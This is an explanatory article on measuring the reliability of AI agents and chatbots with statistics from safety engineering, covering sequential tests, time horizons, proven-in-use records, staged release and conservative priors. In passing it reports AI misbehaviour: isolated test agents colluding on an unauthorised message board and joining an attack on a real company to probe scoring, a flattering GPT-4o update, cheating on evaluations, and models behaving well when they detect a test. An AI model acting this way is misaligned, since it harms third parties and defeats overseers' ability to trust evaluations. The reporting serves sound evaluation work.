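Before starting, the team chooses a good success rate, say 90%, and a bad one, say 80%. It also sets the acceptable risks of rejecting a good agent, say 5%, and of accepting a bad one, say 10%. It keeps a running score that starts at zero. Each success lowers the score by $\ln(0.9/0.8) \approx 0.12$, because a success is slightly more likely from a good agent. Each failure raises it by $\ln(0.2/0.1) \approx 0.69$, because a failure is twice as likely from a bad one. The team accepts the agent if the score falls to $\ln(0.10/0.95) \approx -2.25$ and rejects it if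 the score rises to $\ln(0.90/0.05) \approx 2.89$. Otherwise it runs the agent again.

Twenty successes in a row are enough for acceptance, and each failure adds about six successes to the requirement. Five failures in a row are enough for rejection. Checking the results after every run is legitimate here because the team fixed the limits beforehand and those limits account for repeated checks.

By Wald's formulas, the sequential test takes about 54 runs on average whether the agent's true success rate is 90% or 80%. Bhardwaj's worked example gives 52 and 34 respectively, which don't match the paper's formulas. A test with a fixed number of runs and the same risks of error would need about 100. The sequential test is slowest for an agent that succeeds about 85% of the time, which needs about 80 runs on average and could get either verdict.

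In Bhardwaj's experiment, sequential tests stopped after 22 runs instead of the 100 in a fixed test. But every run passed, so the experiment shows only how quickly the test accepts an agent that never fails. Bhardwaj leaves experiments with deliberately worsened agents for later. The paper also compares tool use, length and other features of the trajectories. This comparison flagged changes in behaviour 86% of the time when the pass rate showed none. Such a change is not a failure, though it may be worth investigating.

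Sequential testing saves few runs when failures are rare. Suppose a good agent fails once in 10,000 runs, a bad one fails once in 1,000, and the team accepts a 5% risk of rejecting a good agent and a 5% risk of accepting a bad one. The team then needs about 3,270 successes in a row to accept an agent, slightly more than the 2,995 in the table of clean tests. The test can still stop early if the agent is bad, because failures quickly raise the score.

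### Success over longer tasks

To estimate a model's time horizon, METR fits a curve to the model's successes and failures on tasks of very different lengths. In a simple form, the chance of success on a task of length $t$ is

$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^b},$$

where $h$ is the 50% time horizon and $b$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Testers can also read off other points on the curve, such as the length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time.

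On one of its task suites, METR estimated a 50% time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, but an 80% time horizon of 27 minutes. The last two rows of this table come from extending the same curve and are not METR's estimates.

| Success rate | Length of task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| 80% | 27 minutes |
| 90% | about 7 minutes |
| 99% | about 7 seconds |

The last row is unrealistic, since nobody tests an agent on seven-second tasks. It shows that a curve fitted to find the 50% point cannot support a claim of high reliability. To support such a claim, testers would need many runs on short, routine tasks that a company would expect the agent to complete 99% of the time.

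The curve is also much flatter than the compounding formula predicts. If the model failed at a constant rate per minute of task length, a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes would imply an 80% horizon of 93 minutes. The curve is probably flatter because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, so the model fails some short ones and succeeds on some long ones. A model with a 50% success rate at a given length may therefore complete half of the tasks every time and the other half never, rather than having an even chance on each.

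Estimates for the strongest models are also limited by a shortage of long tasks. Only five of the 228 tasks in METR's newer suite take a person 16 hours or longer, and METR considers estimates above that length unreliable. A model that passed all five once could still have a failure rate of up to 45% on similar tasks. The estimate can also depend heavily on how METR counts cheating, as it did for GPT-5.6 Sol.

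### Harm along the way

An agent can produce the right result and still do damage. Suppose the billing assistant issues a correct refund but opens another customer's account on the way, or the refund system responds slowly and the assistant retries, refunding the customer twice. A program that checks only for a refund of the right amount would pass both runs. Richard and colleagues list unsafe actions, calls to tools that don't exist and wasteful plans among the failures that scoring by outcome misses.

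If the assistant fails outright on 10% of tasks and does such damage on 2% of the rest, its failure probability is 11.8%, but the outcome scores will show 10%. The missing 1.8 percentage points change the average little but may include the most serious failures.

Testers can catch many of these failures by comparing the whole sandbox before and after each run, instead of looking only for the expected change. They can also write rules that a program checks against the record of tool calls, such as "never open an account that belongs to someone else". If 500 runs produce no breach of that rule, the breach rate could still be as high as about 0.6% at 95% confidence, which would mean up to about 60 breaches a day in a service that handles 10,000 tasks daily.

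The sandbox also has to make it possible for the agent to do damage. The agent can't open the wrong account if the testers created only one, and it can't issue a refund twice if the simulated refund system always responds immediately.

### Runs that affect one another

Separate runs of an agent can influence each other in ways that separate chatbot replies usually do not. One run may leave files that the next run finds. An agent with a memory carries information from one task to the next, so its first and fiftieth tasks are not trials of the same system. Richard and colleagues point out that its behaviour can change in this way while the software version stays the same, so nothing prompts a retest. Testers can clear the memory before each run, which restores independence but means testing a system that nobody will use. Or they can treat a whole history, such as a month of work, as one trial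 and repeat it from the beginning.

Agents that run at the same time can also cooperate. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. According to METR's investigation, they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a real company that hosts AI models. METR judged that the attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the test's scoring worked. A score that recorded only whether each agent completed its task would not have shown the attack.

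If the 1,200 runs had been independent, testers could have estimated the chance that an agent joins such an attack at 58%, with a standard error of 1.4 percentage points. But the agents were reading one another's messages, so the 700 that joined did not decide independently. In another test of the same size, none or nearly all of the agents might have joined. The incident proves that such an attack can happen, but it provides very little evidence of how often.

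The same mistake is more dangerous when testers see no failures. If none of 1,200 independent agents had attacked anyone, the rule of three would give each agent less than a 0.25% chance of attacking. But if the agents can communicate, a cautious tester would count the whole group as one trial, as Kaur does with a red-team session. To show with 95% confidence that a group of 1,200 has less than a 5% chance of launching an attack, testers would need 59 separate groups with no attacks, or 70,800 agents in all.

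## Does a record of past use count as evidence of reliability?

Few teams could run 70,800 agents to test for one kind of attack, but a popular service completes that many tasks in minutes. A record of past use can therefore contain far more demands than any test. Safety engineers call a system "proven in use" when the claim that it is reliable is based on its recorded history in service.

### Counting hours without failure

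The best-known guidance on claiming reliability from past use is Annex D to Part 7 of IEC 61508 (IEC, 2000), an international standard for electronic safety systems. The standard sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs) according to how rarely they must fail. Annex D lists how much past use each level requires, calculated with the same formulas as for a test without failures.

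| Level | Failure probability per demand | Clean demands needed, 99% confidence | Dangerous failures per hour | Clean hours needed, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | $10^{-2}$ to $10^{-1}$ | 460 | $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$ | 4.6 million |
| SIL 2 | $10^{-3}$ to $10^{-2}$ | 4,600 | $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$ | 46 million |
| SIL 3 | $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-3}$ | 46,000 | $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$ | 460 million |
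| SIL 4 | $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-4}$ | 460,000 | $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-8}$ | 4.6 billion |

Annex D uses the strict end of each range. A claim at only the lenient end of SIL 1, one failure per 100,000 hours, needs 460,000 failure-free hours. A textbook chapter, *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, rounds this to nearly 500,000 and describes the result as 99% confidence that the software will run for 100,000 hours without a failure. That is too strong, because software exactly at the limit has only a 37% chance of running that long without a failure. With the flat prior that Littlewood and Strigini used, software that has run for 460,000 hours without a failure has about an 82% chance of running another 100,000 without one.

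One machine would take more than 52 years to run for 460,000 hours, but 1,000 machines would reach that total in about 19 days, so engineers are keen to add up the hours from many installations.

### When the hours count

IEC allows this only if every site ran the same version that the new system will use, the mix of inputs is similar, and there is an effective process for reporting failures. The formulas also assume that the runs are independent.

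Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, object that many developers put their hours into the formulas without checking such conditions. They insist that the mix of inputs has to be identical in past use and in the new application, because a small difference can matter enormously. Some critical software has a maintenance mode, switched on by a particular combination of inputs, in which it stops doing its job. Suppose that combination never occurred in 100 million recorded demands but occurs once in 10,000 demands in the new application. The record supports a failure probability below $3 \times 10^{-8}$ per demand, at 95% confidence, but in the new application the software will fail more than 3,000 times as often as that.

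The records must also include every failure, even one that another fault hides. If one failure went unrecorded in the 460,000 hours, the 99% bound should have been about one failure per 69,000 hours instead of one per 100,000.

Even engineers who know a system well can miss something it depends on. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a developer who assured assessors that a program did not depend on satellite navigation signals. When the assessors switched on a jammer, the program soon stopped working properly. A record of use in places with good reception would not have revealed this dependence.

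Independence is easiest to justify for software such as a reactor's protection system, which returns to the same starting state after each demand. An operating system carries information from one moment to the next, so each hour of operation depends on what has happened since the machine started. Ladkin and Littlewood imagine a client who wants to run a SIL 3 function on an operating system with 100 million hours of use without a failure. That record would be enough for the least strict SIL 3 target, though not for the figure in Annex D. But because the hours are not independent, they count everything from start-up to shutdown as a single trial. The same sequence of inputs will almost never occur twice, and they see no practical way to show that future use will match the record. Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, calls the exercise "close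 to infeasible", although Annex D recommends its approach particularly for operating systems.

This argument is partly too strict. If past and future sessions were random draws from the same distribution, the past ones could be evidence about the future ones without any session repeating, just as 3,000 random conversations can support a claim about conversations that have not happened yet. The main obstacle is that the recorded sessions came from other machines doing other jobs, so it is hard to show that the distributions match.

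Other engineers reject the whole approach. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, describe a program that mishandles 29 February. If it starts on 1 March 2016, it will run for 35,040 hours without a failure and then fail on 29 February 2020. Pooling hours from many copies makes the error larger. A thousand copies would together run for 35 million hours without a failure, enough to claim less than one failure in about 11.7 million hours. Each copy actually fails about once every 35,000 hours on average, more than 300 times as often. The copies are not independent because they all share a calendar. Daniels and Tudor conclude that running a million copies for an hour gives no confidence that the software will run for two hours.

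Littlewood and Strigini (2022), in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*, reply that failing to sample all the dates on which a program will run is a textbook mistake, and no reason to give up statistics. Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, argues that the examples violate the conditions of the statistical model they are meant to discredit. Both sides still accept that the arithmetic means nothing when those conditions fail. Littlewood and Strigini also accept that some aircraft systems have an extraordinarily good record after decades of flying. But that record came from massive use, so it was not available to support the same claim before the aircraft entered service.

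### What a fleet's record can show

The robotaxi company Waymo publishes one of the most detailed records of any system in service. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five areas of the United States. The company compares its crashes with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction |
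|---|---|---|---|
| Someone seriously injured or killed | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |

Waymo counts its own crashes, whoever was at fault, from the reports it must file with federal regulators. The human rates come from police records and mileage in the same counties, weighted towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most. For crashes with any injury, Waymo also adjusts the human rate for the estimated 32% that go unreported. It doesn't do this for the other two types, which probably makes human drivers look safer than they are.

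The 95% reduction is based on only about three serious crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. With a count that small, the true average could by chance be anywhere from about 0.6 to 8.8, which would make the reduction between 85% and 99%. Even an 85% reduction would be a large improvement. But the category combines deaths with serious injuries, so it can't show how the car's death rate compares with that of human drivers. At the national rate, human drivers would have had only about three fatal accidents over this distance.

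The comparison leaves out freeways, none of the cities gets much snow, and Waymo can't adjust for the time of day. The cars also drive only on city roads mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). Waymo changed its software many times over those miles, so the record reflects a series of versions and the company that maintained them. Under IEC's rule, hours driven on an old version would not count towards a new one. Waymo uses a separate safety case to decide whether a release is safe enough, and checks the crash record afterwards.

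Waymo's safety record did not reveal that its cars sometimes passed school buses illegally. By September 2025 the cars had driven 127 million miles, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025). On 22 September one of them failed to stay stopped for a school bus in Atlanta, and the school district in Austin, Texas, later documented 19 cases of cars illegally passing its buses. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* reports a recall of software released from 20 August until just before 5 November. Most of the 127 million miles therefore came from earlier software and could not have revealed a fault in these releases. Illegally passing a bus also doesn't appear in a table of crashes unless the car hits somebody. Regulators learned of the problem from a news report and a school district.

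Waymo's software needed a new reliability record even after it was repaired. According to School Bus Fleet, five of the 19 cases in Austin came after Waymo had written to the district that updates were in place. Another followed on 12 January 2026, and US accident investigators at the NTSB found that a remote assistant in Michigan had answered "No" to a prompt from the car. The car then drove past the bus while its stop arms were out. Five other vehicles passed the same bus, so human drivers make this mistake too. The reliability record needs to cover the remote assistant as well as the software.

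### Do the conditions hold for a chatbot?

Language models can collect failure-free demands far faster than cars can collect miles. ChatGPT had about 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. A service that handles a billion messages a day would reach Annex D's 460,000 demands for SIL 4 in 40 seconds, but it lacks the conditions under which those demands would count as evidence of reliability.

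The randomness in a model's answers is the least serious obstacle to using past use as evidence of reliability. Ladkin and Littlewood restrict their mathematics to programs that always give the same output for the same input, but a model that draws its answers independently from fixed probabilities still has a constant chance of failing on a random demand. Memory is a bigger problem because, as with agents, successive conversations are no longer trials of the same system.

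Model versions change within months, sometimes within days. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. Hundreds of millions of people had used earlier versions of GPT-4o, but their experience was little help in predicting how the update would behave.

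OpenAI had tried the update on a small group of real users before releasing it. The company reported that these users seemed to like it and that its standard tests looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. If answers are judged by whether users approve of them, flattery counts as a success. A trial with a hundred times as many users would only have measured more precisely how much people liked the update.

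OpenAI also acknowledged that people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier. This made flattery a more serious failure, because flattering someone about a plan to stop taking medicine could do far more harm than flattering them about a poem.

A new version can quickly rebuild a record of single replies. At a billion messages a day, it handles more than 40 million in an hour. But some failures develop over weeks, such as a lonely person's growing dependence on a chatbot, and adding users does not shorten the time needed to observe them. Daniels and Tudor's objection about a million copies running for one hour is strongest for these failures.

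### Failures that nobody reports

Suppose someone notices only a share $d$ of a service's failures. If nobody notices any failure in $n$ independent demands, the 95% upper bound on the failure probability is about

$$\frac{3}{n\,d}.$$

With a billion messages and perfect detection, the bound is three in a billion. If users report only one failure in 1,000, the bound rises to three in a million, or up to 3,000 failures a day at a billion messages a day. The company can't learn this fraction, $d$, from the reports themselves. It has to find failures another way, such as by having people read a random sample of conversations, and then check how many of those failures users had reported. People who believe a wrong answer have no reason to complain about it, so $d$ may be very small for the failures that matter most.

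Failures can also become known late. In June 2026 an AI agent accessed a portal for Medicare, part of the US public health insurance system, but the access became known only in August. A record compiled in July would have counted June as a month without such a failure. A count of weeks without a failure therefore has to leave out the most recent ones, unless the company can show how quickly it usually learns of failures.

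Some of the most serious demands are hard to recognize. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated how often users' conversations show signs of a crisis.

| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People a week, with 1.2 billion users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | not given | 1.8 million |
| Explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent | not given | 0.05% | unknown |
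| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 840,000 |

The last column assumes that the shares have not changed since. These figures count demands, not failures. No test before release could have shown how many people would talk to a chatbot about suicide. OpenAI cautioned that such conversations are so rare that small differences in method can change the estimates considerably.

Deciding how many of the replies failed is harder still. OpenAI asked clinicians to judge replies to such conversations, and the clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. On more than 1,000 conversations about suicide and self-harm, the company's automated grader rated 91% of a new model's replies acceptable, compared with 77% for the previous version. OpenAI chose these conversations for their difficulty, so the remaining 9% doesn't measure how often replies fail in real use. A suicide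 would also usually happen after the conversation, where the company can't see it.

### Releasing in stages

A company can turn early use into a planned test by releasing a new version to a few people first and to more only if nothing goes wrong. Suppose the billing service handles a million conversations a day. It gives the new assistant to a random 0.1% of customers for three days, then to 1%, 10% and everyone, and reviews the results after each stage. For now, assume the reviews find every serious failure.

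| Stage | Customers | Conversations in three days | Failure probability ruled out if none fails (95% confidence) | Failures to expect in the next stage at that limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 3,000 | above 1 in 1,000 | 30 |
| 2 | 1% | 30,000 | above 1 in 10,000 | 30 |
| 3 | 10% | 300,000 | above 1 in 100,000 | 30 |
| 4 | all | 3 million | above 1 in a million | 3 in the next three days |

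The number 30 comes from increasing the number of customers tenfold at each stage. After a stage of $n$ conversations with no failures, the failure probability could still be as high as $3/n$, so a stage $r$ times as large could produce up to about $3r$ failures. That is 30 with tenfold steps, and it would be six if the company only doubled the number of customers each time. But doubling would require ten further stages after the first instead of three, and those stages would take 30 days instead of nine.

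The stages are quite good at stopping a bad version. An assistant that fails once in 10,000 conversations has a 74% chance of passing the first stage but only a 5% chance of passing the second, so fewer than 4% of such assistants would reach the third. If the company released the assistant to everyone after only 300 clean tests, the upper limit on its failure rate would be 1%, and there could be up to 30,000 failures in the first three days.

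These numbers depend on how well and how fast the company notices failures. If reviewers find only one failure in ten, every limit in the table becomes ten times weaker, and each new stage could produce 300 failures. If the company noticed each failure immediately and stopped at the first, one customer would suffer instead of 30. With a delay like the one in the Medicare case, all four stages would end weeks before anyone knew that the first had gone wrong.

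The company should keep the old version running for everyone else, so that a change in what customers ask affects both groups and doesn't look like a fault in the new assistant. It should also choose the early group at random, since volunteers tend to be more patient and skilled than other users. Even a random group can miss failures that appear only at certain times or with more users. Three days of use in July can't show how a robotaxi handles school buses in September, and an attacker who would find a weakness may not be among the first 0.1% of users.

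Staged release also makes customers the subjects of an experiment, usually without asking them. Asking for volunteers would solve the consent problem but make the group unrepresentative again. A defender can argue that somebody has to be first and that stages expose far fewer people than an immediate release. This argument is good when the failure is a wrong date on a bill, which the company can correct, but much weaker when the failure is a harmful reply to someone who is thinking about suicide, because a better estimate would not justify 30 such replies. For conversations like these, the company needs strong evidence before the first stage, or it has to pass them to trained people.

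The people at risk may not be users. The Austin school district asked Waymo to keep its robotaxis off the road while children were getting on and off buses. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the company declined to suspend service in school districts because it believed its software fixes were sufficient.

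## Can other evidence make up for too few tests?

Before releasing a new assistant, a company may have only a few hundred clean tests. It usually has other evidence, such as how earlier versions behaved and what safeguards surround the model. Assessors can use Bayesian statistics to express this evidence as a prior, then update it with the test results.

A prior can greatly shorten testing, but most of the confidence may then come from the prior, as in Littlewood and Strigini's example. With a uniform prior, an assessor needs 118 clean conversations to be 95% sure that the billing assistant meets its 2.5% limit. An assessor whose prior is equivalent to 99 clean conversations needs only 19 more, but was already 92% sure before the first test. With a prior equivalent to 118 clean conversations, the company could skip testing. The calculation is the same whether the prior is based on good evidence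 or wishful thinking.

### The worst prior that fits

Few people can say how plausible they find every possible failure probability. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) proposes that assessors state only one belief and then calculate with the worst prior consistent with it. Researchers call this conservative Bayesian inference.

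Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that a system's failure probability is no higher than $y = 10^{-4}$, which leaves a doubt of $x = 0.1$. Before any tests, the worst prior puts 90% of the belief at exactly $10^{-4}$ and the other 10% on a system that always fails. The chance that the next demand fails is then

$$x + y - xy = 0.10009.$$

One clean demand rules out a system that always fails. After $n$ clean demands, the worst prior puts the 10% on some failure probability $z$ that is high enough to do damage but low enough for the system to have survived the tests. The chance that the next demand fails becomes

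$$\frac{y(1-y)^n(1-x) + z(1-z)^n x}{(1-y)^n(1-x) + (1-z)^n x},$$

where $z$ is the value that makes the fraction as large as possible. It is usually a little above $1/n$. The table compares the result with that of an assessor who treats every failure probability as equally plausible.

| Clean demands | Failures to assume per 100,000, all values equally plausible | Failures to assume per 100,000, 90% confidence in $10^{-4}$ |
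|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50,000 | 10,009 |
| 100 | 980 | 49 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 14 |
| 10,000 | 10.0 | 10.4 |
| 100,000 | 1.0 | 10.0 |

After 1,000 demands, the stated belief lowers the estimate sevenfold. After 100,000, it keeps the estimate higher than it would otherwise be, because the worst-case prior assigns no probability to failure rates below $10^{-4}$. The method also doesn't check whether the belief is justified. If the assessor had claimed 90% confidence in a failure rate of $10^{-6}$, the same 1,000 demands would have given an estimate of 4 failures per 100,000 demands instead of 14.

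Bishop and colleagues examined an argument they had met in real safety cases, in which an assessor who is very confident that the probability of failure per demand is no higher than $10^{-5}$ claims only $10^{-3}$ and treats that weaker figure as certain. Without tests, this hardly ever works, because the remaining doubt dominates the result. An assessor would need 99.91% confidence in $10^{-4}$ to justify treating $10^{-3}$ as certain. A few tests help a lot, though. For someone who is 99% confident in 0.0005, the failure probability to assume falls from 0.0105 to 0.00057 after only 50 demands without a failure.

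Even a prior meant to express ignorance can greatly reduce the number of tests needed. Under Littlewood and Wright's uniform prior, 4,602 failure-free demands give a 99% chance that the next 46 will also succeed. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, kept only three facts about that prior: how much belief it puts on failure probabilities below $10^{-6}$, between $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-4}$, and above $10^{-4}$. With the worst prior that fits those facts, the same claim takes 46,861 failure-free demands, so the smooth shape of the uniform prior had reduced the requirement by about 42,000 tests. If one demand fails, the totals are 9,229 with the uniform prior and 52,320 with the worst prior.

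### When a perfect record stops helping

All of these calculations assume independent tests. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, let the assessor doubt this by including a separate probability that one failure follows another. In the extreme case, a system that passes the first test passes all the rest, so a perfect record of any length is no stronger evidence than a single success.

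In their examples, assessors who had a 5% suspicion of this kind became more confident as clean tests accumulated, but their confidence then peaked and fell towards zero. A simpler example with invented numbers shows why. An assessor wants a failure probability below $10^{-4}$ and considers three possibilities. There is a 90% chance that the system is good and fails once in 100,000 demands, a 5% chance that it fails once in 1,000, and a 5% chance that it fails once in 1,000 in real use but never in the tests.

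| Clean tests | Confidence that the system is good |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 93% |
| 5,000 | 94% |
| 100,000 | 87% |
| 300,000 | 47% |
| 1 million | 0.1% |

The first few thousand tests nearly eliminate the ordinary bad system. But even the good system would have only about one chance in 22,000 of passing a million tests, so after that many passes, a test that cannot detect failures becomes the better explanation. Salako and Zhao mention that the tests may be unrepresentatively easy or the oracle faulty. With a language model, the judge may be unable to recognize a certain kind of failure, or the model may behave well whenever it recognizes a test. More tests of the same kind would not help, so the company would have to check the tests themselves.

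### Claims that a program has no faults

Confidence collapses in this example because the assessor believes that even a good system fails sometimes. A program with no faults would pass a million tests. Bishop and colleagues therefore let the assessor assign some probability to a failure rate of exactly zero. Suppose the assessor with 90% confidence in $10^{-4}$ thinks there is a 50% chance that the program is faultless. After 10,000 clean demands, the worst case is 2.7 failures per 100,000 demands instead of 10.4, and after 100,000 clean demands it is 0.2 instead of 10.

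Strigini and Wright, in *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection*, note that this kind of claim also helps show that a system will never fail in its lifetime. A program with a 90% chance of being faultless has at least a 90% chance of never failing, however long people use it. By contrast, a program known to fail once in a million demands has almost no chance of handling ten million without a failure.

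The evidence has to come mainly from the program itself. Bishop and colleagues imagine an expert who argues that a system has a very simple job and a simple design, and that formal verification (a mathematical proof that the code meets its specification) supports parts of it. They expect experts to be more comfortable arguing this than assigning a tiny failure probability to a complicated system. But one failure disproves the argument, as Salako and Muhammad point out. If the assessor has stated little else, the worst-case chance of future success can drop to zero after that failure, however many demands have succeeded.

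This argument doesn't clearly carry over to a language model. Nobody has a specification of good answers that could be used to prove the model correct, and the temperature formula gives every token some probability, so a bad answer usually remains possible unless the sampling program cuts off unlikely tokens. The argument could apply to a small program that runs beside the model. For example, if customers' accounts can be reached only through a program that refuses any refund larger than the late fee, that program may well be faultless in enforcing the limit.

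### Claims that a new version is no worse

Salako and Zhao also mention work by Littlewood and colleagues on replacing a system with one that people believe to be better. If the new version is certainly no worse, the old version's record counts as evidence that the new one is reliable. If the assessor doubts this, the same calculation as before applies.

Suppose the old billing assistant's record justifies a failure probability of at most three in a million, and the company is 95% sure that the new version is no worse. Before any testing, the new version's worst-case failure probability is about 5%. After 1,000 conversations without a failure, it is 22 in a million. Without the old record, an assessor who began by treating every failure probability as equally plausible would have to assume about 1,000 in a million after the same tests.

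The 95% is hard to justify. A programmer who repairs a conventional program may change a few lines, and reviewers can check that the rest is the same. Even so, about one correction in seven was faulty in the experiments that Hatton cites. Further training can change weights throughout a language model, and may reduce one kind of failure while increasing another. For example, help with violent crime became rarer between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, while misstated or invented tool results became more common. The company would therefore need to make the claim separately for each kind of failure. OpenAI could not have made it for flattery in the 2025 update of GPT-4o, because it had no test for flattery.

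### Safeguards that fail together

Developers also put safeguards around a model, such as a filter that checks each reply before the user sees it. Suppose the model writes a dangerous reply to one request in 1,000, and the filter misses one dangerous reply in 100. Multiplying the two rates gives one failure in 100,000 requests, but only if the model's dangerous replies are no harder for the filter to catch than other dangerous replies.

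The classic evidence against assuming independence comes from ordinary software. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether programs written separately fail independently. Butler and Finelli describe this experiment, which used 27 versions and a million inputs. Ganssle, who writes a blog about embedded software, quotes Knight and Leveson's conclusion that independence has to be rejected "at the 99% confidence level" for the problem they studied. Some supporters of multi-version programming objected, and Knight and Leveson accused them of making inaccurate statements about the work in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

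Majority voting among three versions still brought considerable benefits on average in the same experiment, according to Burns and Littlewood's *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*. However, nobody can calculate the size of the benefit by multiplying the versions' failure probabilities. This matters again because cheap code from language models has led people to experiment with many versions of a program, as The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports. Versions written by one model might well share its misunderstandings.

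For the filter, let $f(x)$ be the chance that the model writes a dangerous reply to request $x$, and $g(x)$ the chance that the filter misses it. If $\bar f$ and $\bar g$ are their averages over real use, the chance that both fail is

$$\sum_x P(x)\,f(x)\,g(x) = \bar f\,\bar g + \mathrm{Cov}(f,g).$$

The covariance is positive if the requests that defeat the model also tend to defeat the filter. In this invented example, one request in 100 is disguised, for instance by being written in a code or a rare language.

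| Requests | Share | Model writes a dangerous reply | Filter would miss it | Both fail, per million requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 99% | 0.01% | 0.2% | 0.2 |
| Disguised | 1% | 9% | 80% | 720 |
| All | 100% | 0.1% | 1% | 720 |

The averages match the original figures, but 720 dangerous replies per million get through instead of 10. The covariance can also be negative, for example if the developer trains the filter on the model's mistakes.

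The company could avoid the assumption by testing the filter only on replies that the model really got wrong. In the example, the filter would miss 72% of them, and $0.001 \times 0.72$ gives the correct rate. But to show that the filter misses fewer than 1%, testers would need it to catch all of 299 dangerous replies. Collecting that many would take about 299,000 requests, as many as a failure-free test of the model and filter together. Steering the model to misbehave would produce dangerous replies faster, but they might not be the ones that are hardest for the filter to catch.

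Adding more safeguards increases the error from multiplying their failure rates. Four safeguards that each stop 90% of attacks would let through one in 10,000 if they failed independently. But attackers will look for a trick that defeats all four, and if one attack in 50 uses such a trick, at least 2% will get through, which is 200 times as many.

### A simple second safeguard

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found a case in which multiplication does work. They consider a system with two channels, A and B, which is safe as long as either one works. Channel A is complicated and certainly has faults, so its developers claim only a low failure probability. Channel B is so simple, and its developers have analysed it so thoroughly, that it may be perfect. The chance that the system fails on a demand is then at most

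$$\text{(failure probability of A)} \times \text{(probability that B is imperfect)}.$$

The system fails only if channels A and B both fail, and B can fail only if it is imperfect. Whether B is imperfect doesn't change from one demand to the next, so a demand that is difficult for A can't make B more likely to be imperfect. Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013), in *Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand*, restate the product of A's probability of failure and B's probability of imperfection as an upper bound on the system's probability of failure. The bound is cautious because it assumes that an imperfect B fails every time A does.

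Suppose the billing assistant tries to refund more than the late fee in one task in 1,000, and a short program blocks any refund above that amount. If reviewers estimate a 2% chance that the program has any fault, excessive refunds get through in at most one task in 50,000. Showing this by testing the whole system would take about 150,000 tasks in which no excessive refund gets through.

The 2% is still a judgement. Burns and Littlewood warn that the estimates of A's failure rate and B's chance of a fault may be linked, even though the two events are independent. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that the developer was careful, in which case A fails once in 10,000 demands and B has a 1% chance of a fault. If the developer was careless, A fails once in 100 demands and B has a 40% chance of a fault. Multiplying A's average failure rate by B's average chance of a fault gives about 5 failures in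 100,000 demands, but multiplying the figures within each case and then averaging the results gives 40.

The British regulators of the Sizewell B reactor relied on a simple backup, though less formally. According to Bishop and colleagues, experts could not agree that the evidence supported a failure probability of $10^{-4}$ for the protection software. A review found that $10^{-3}$ would be enough, partly because the plant had a simpler hardware system that supported a stronger claim of reliability. A company with a language model can also rely on a simple backup where a simple rule can prevent the harm, as with refunds. No short program can recognize every set of dangerous instructions, so the backup for those is usually another neural network, and nobody can plausibly claim that it is perfect.

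### Priors for language models

*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) presents HIP-LLM, the most direct attempt to bring cautious priors to language models. The method uses a range of priors and reports the range of answers they produce. For example, if a coin lands heads three times in ten tosses and the assessor accepts any Beta prior with both parameters between 1 and 3, the estimated chance of heads lies between 29% and 43%.

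HIP-LLM groups tasks into related kinds, such as two sorts of programming problem, and uses results on one kind to help estimate reliability on the other. It then weights each kind by how often users ask for it and calculates the chance that the model handles the next $n$ tasks without a failure. The method assumes that every task starts in a fresh session, so it doesn't cover agents or chatbots with a memory.

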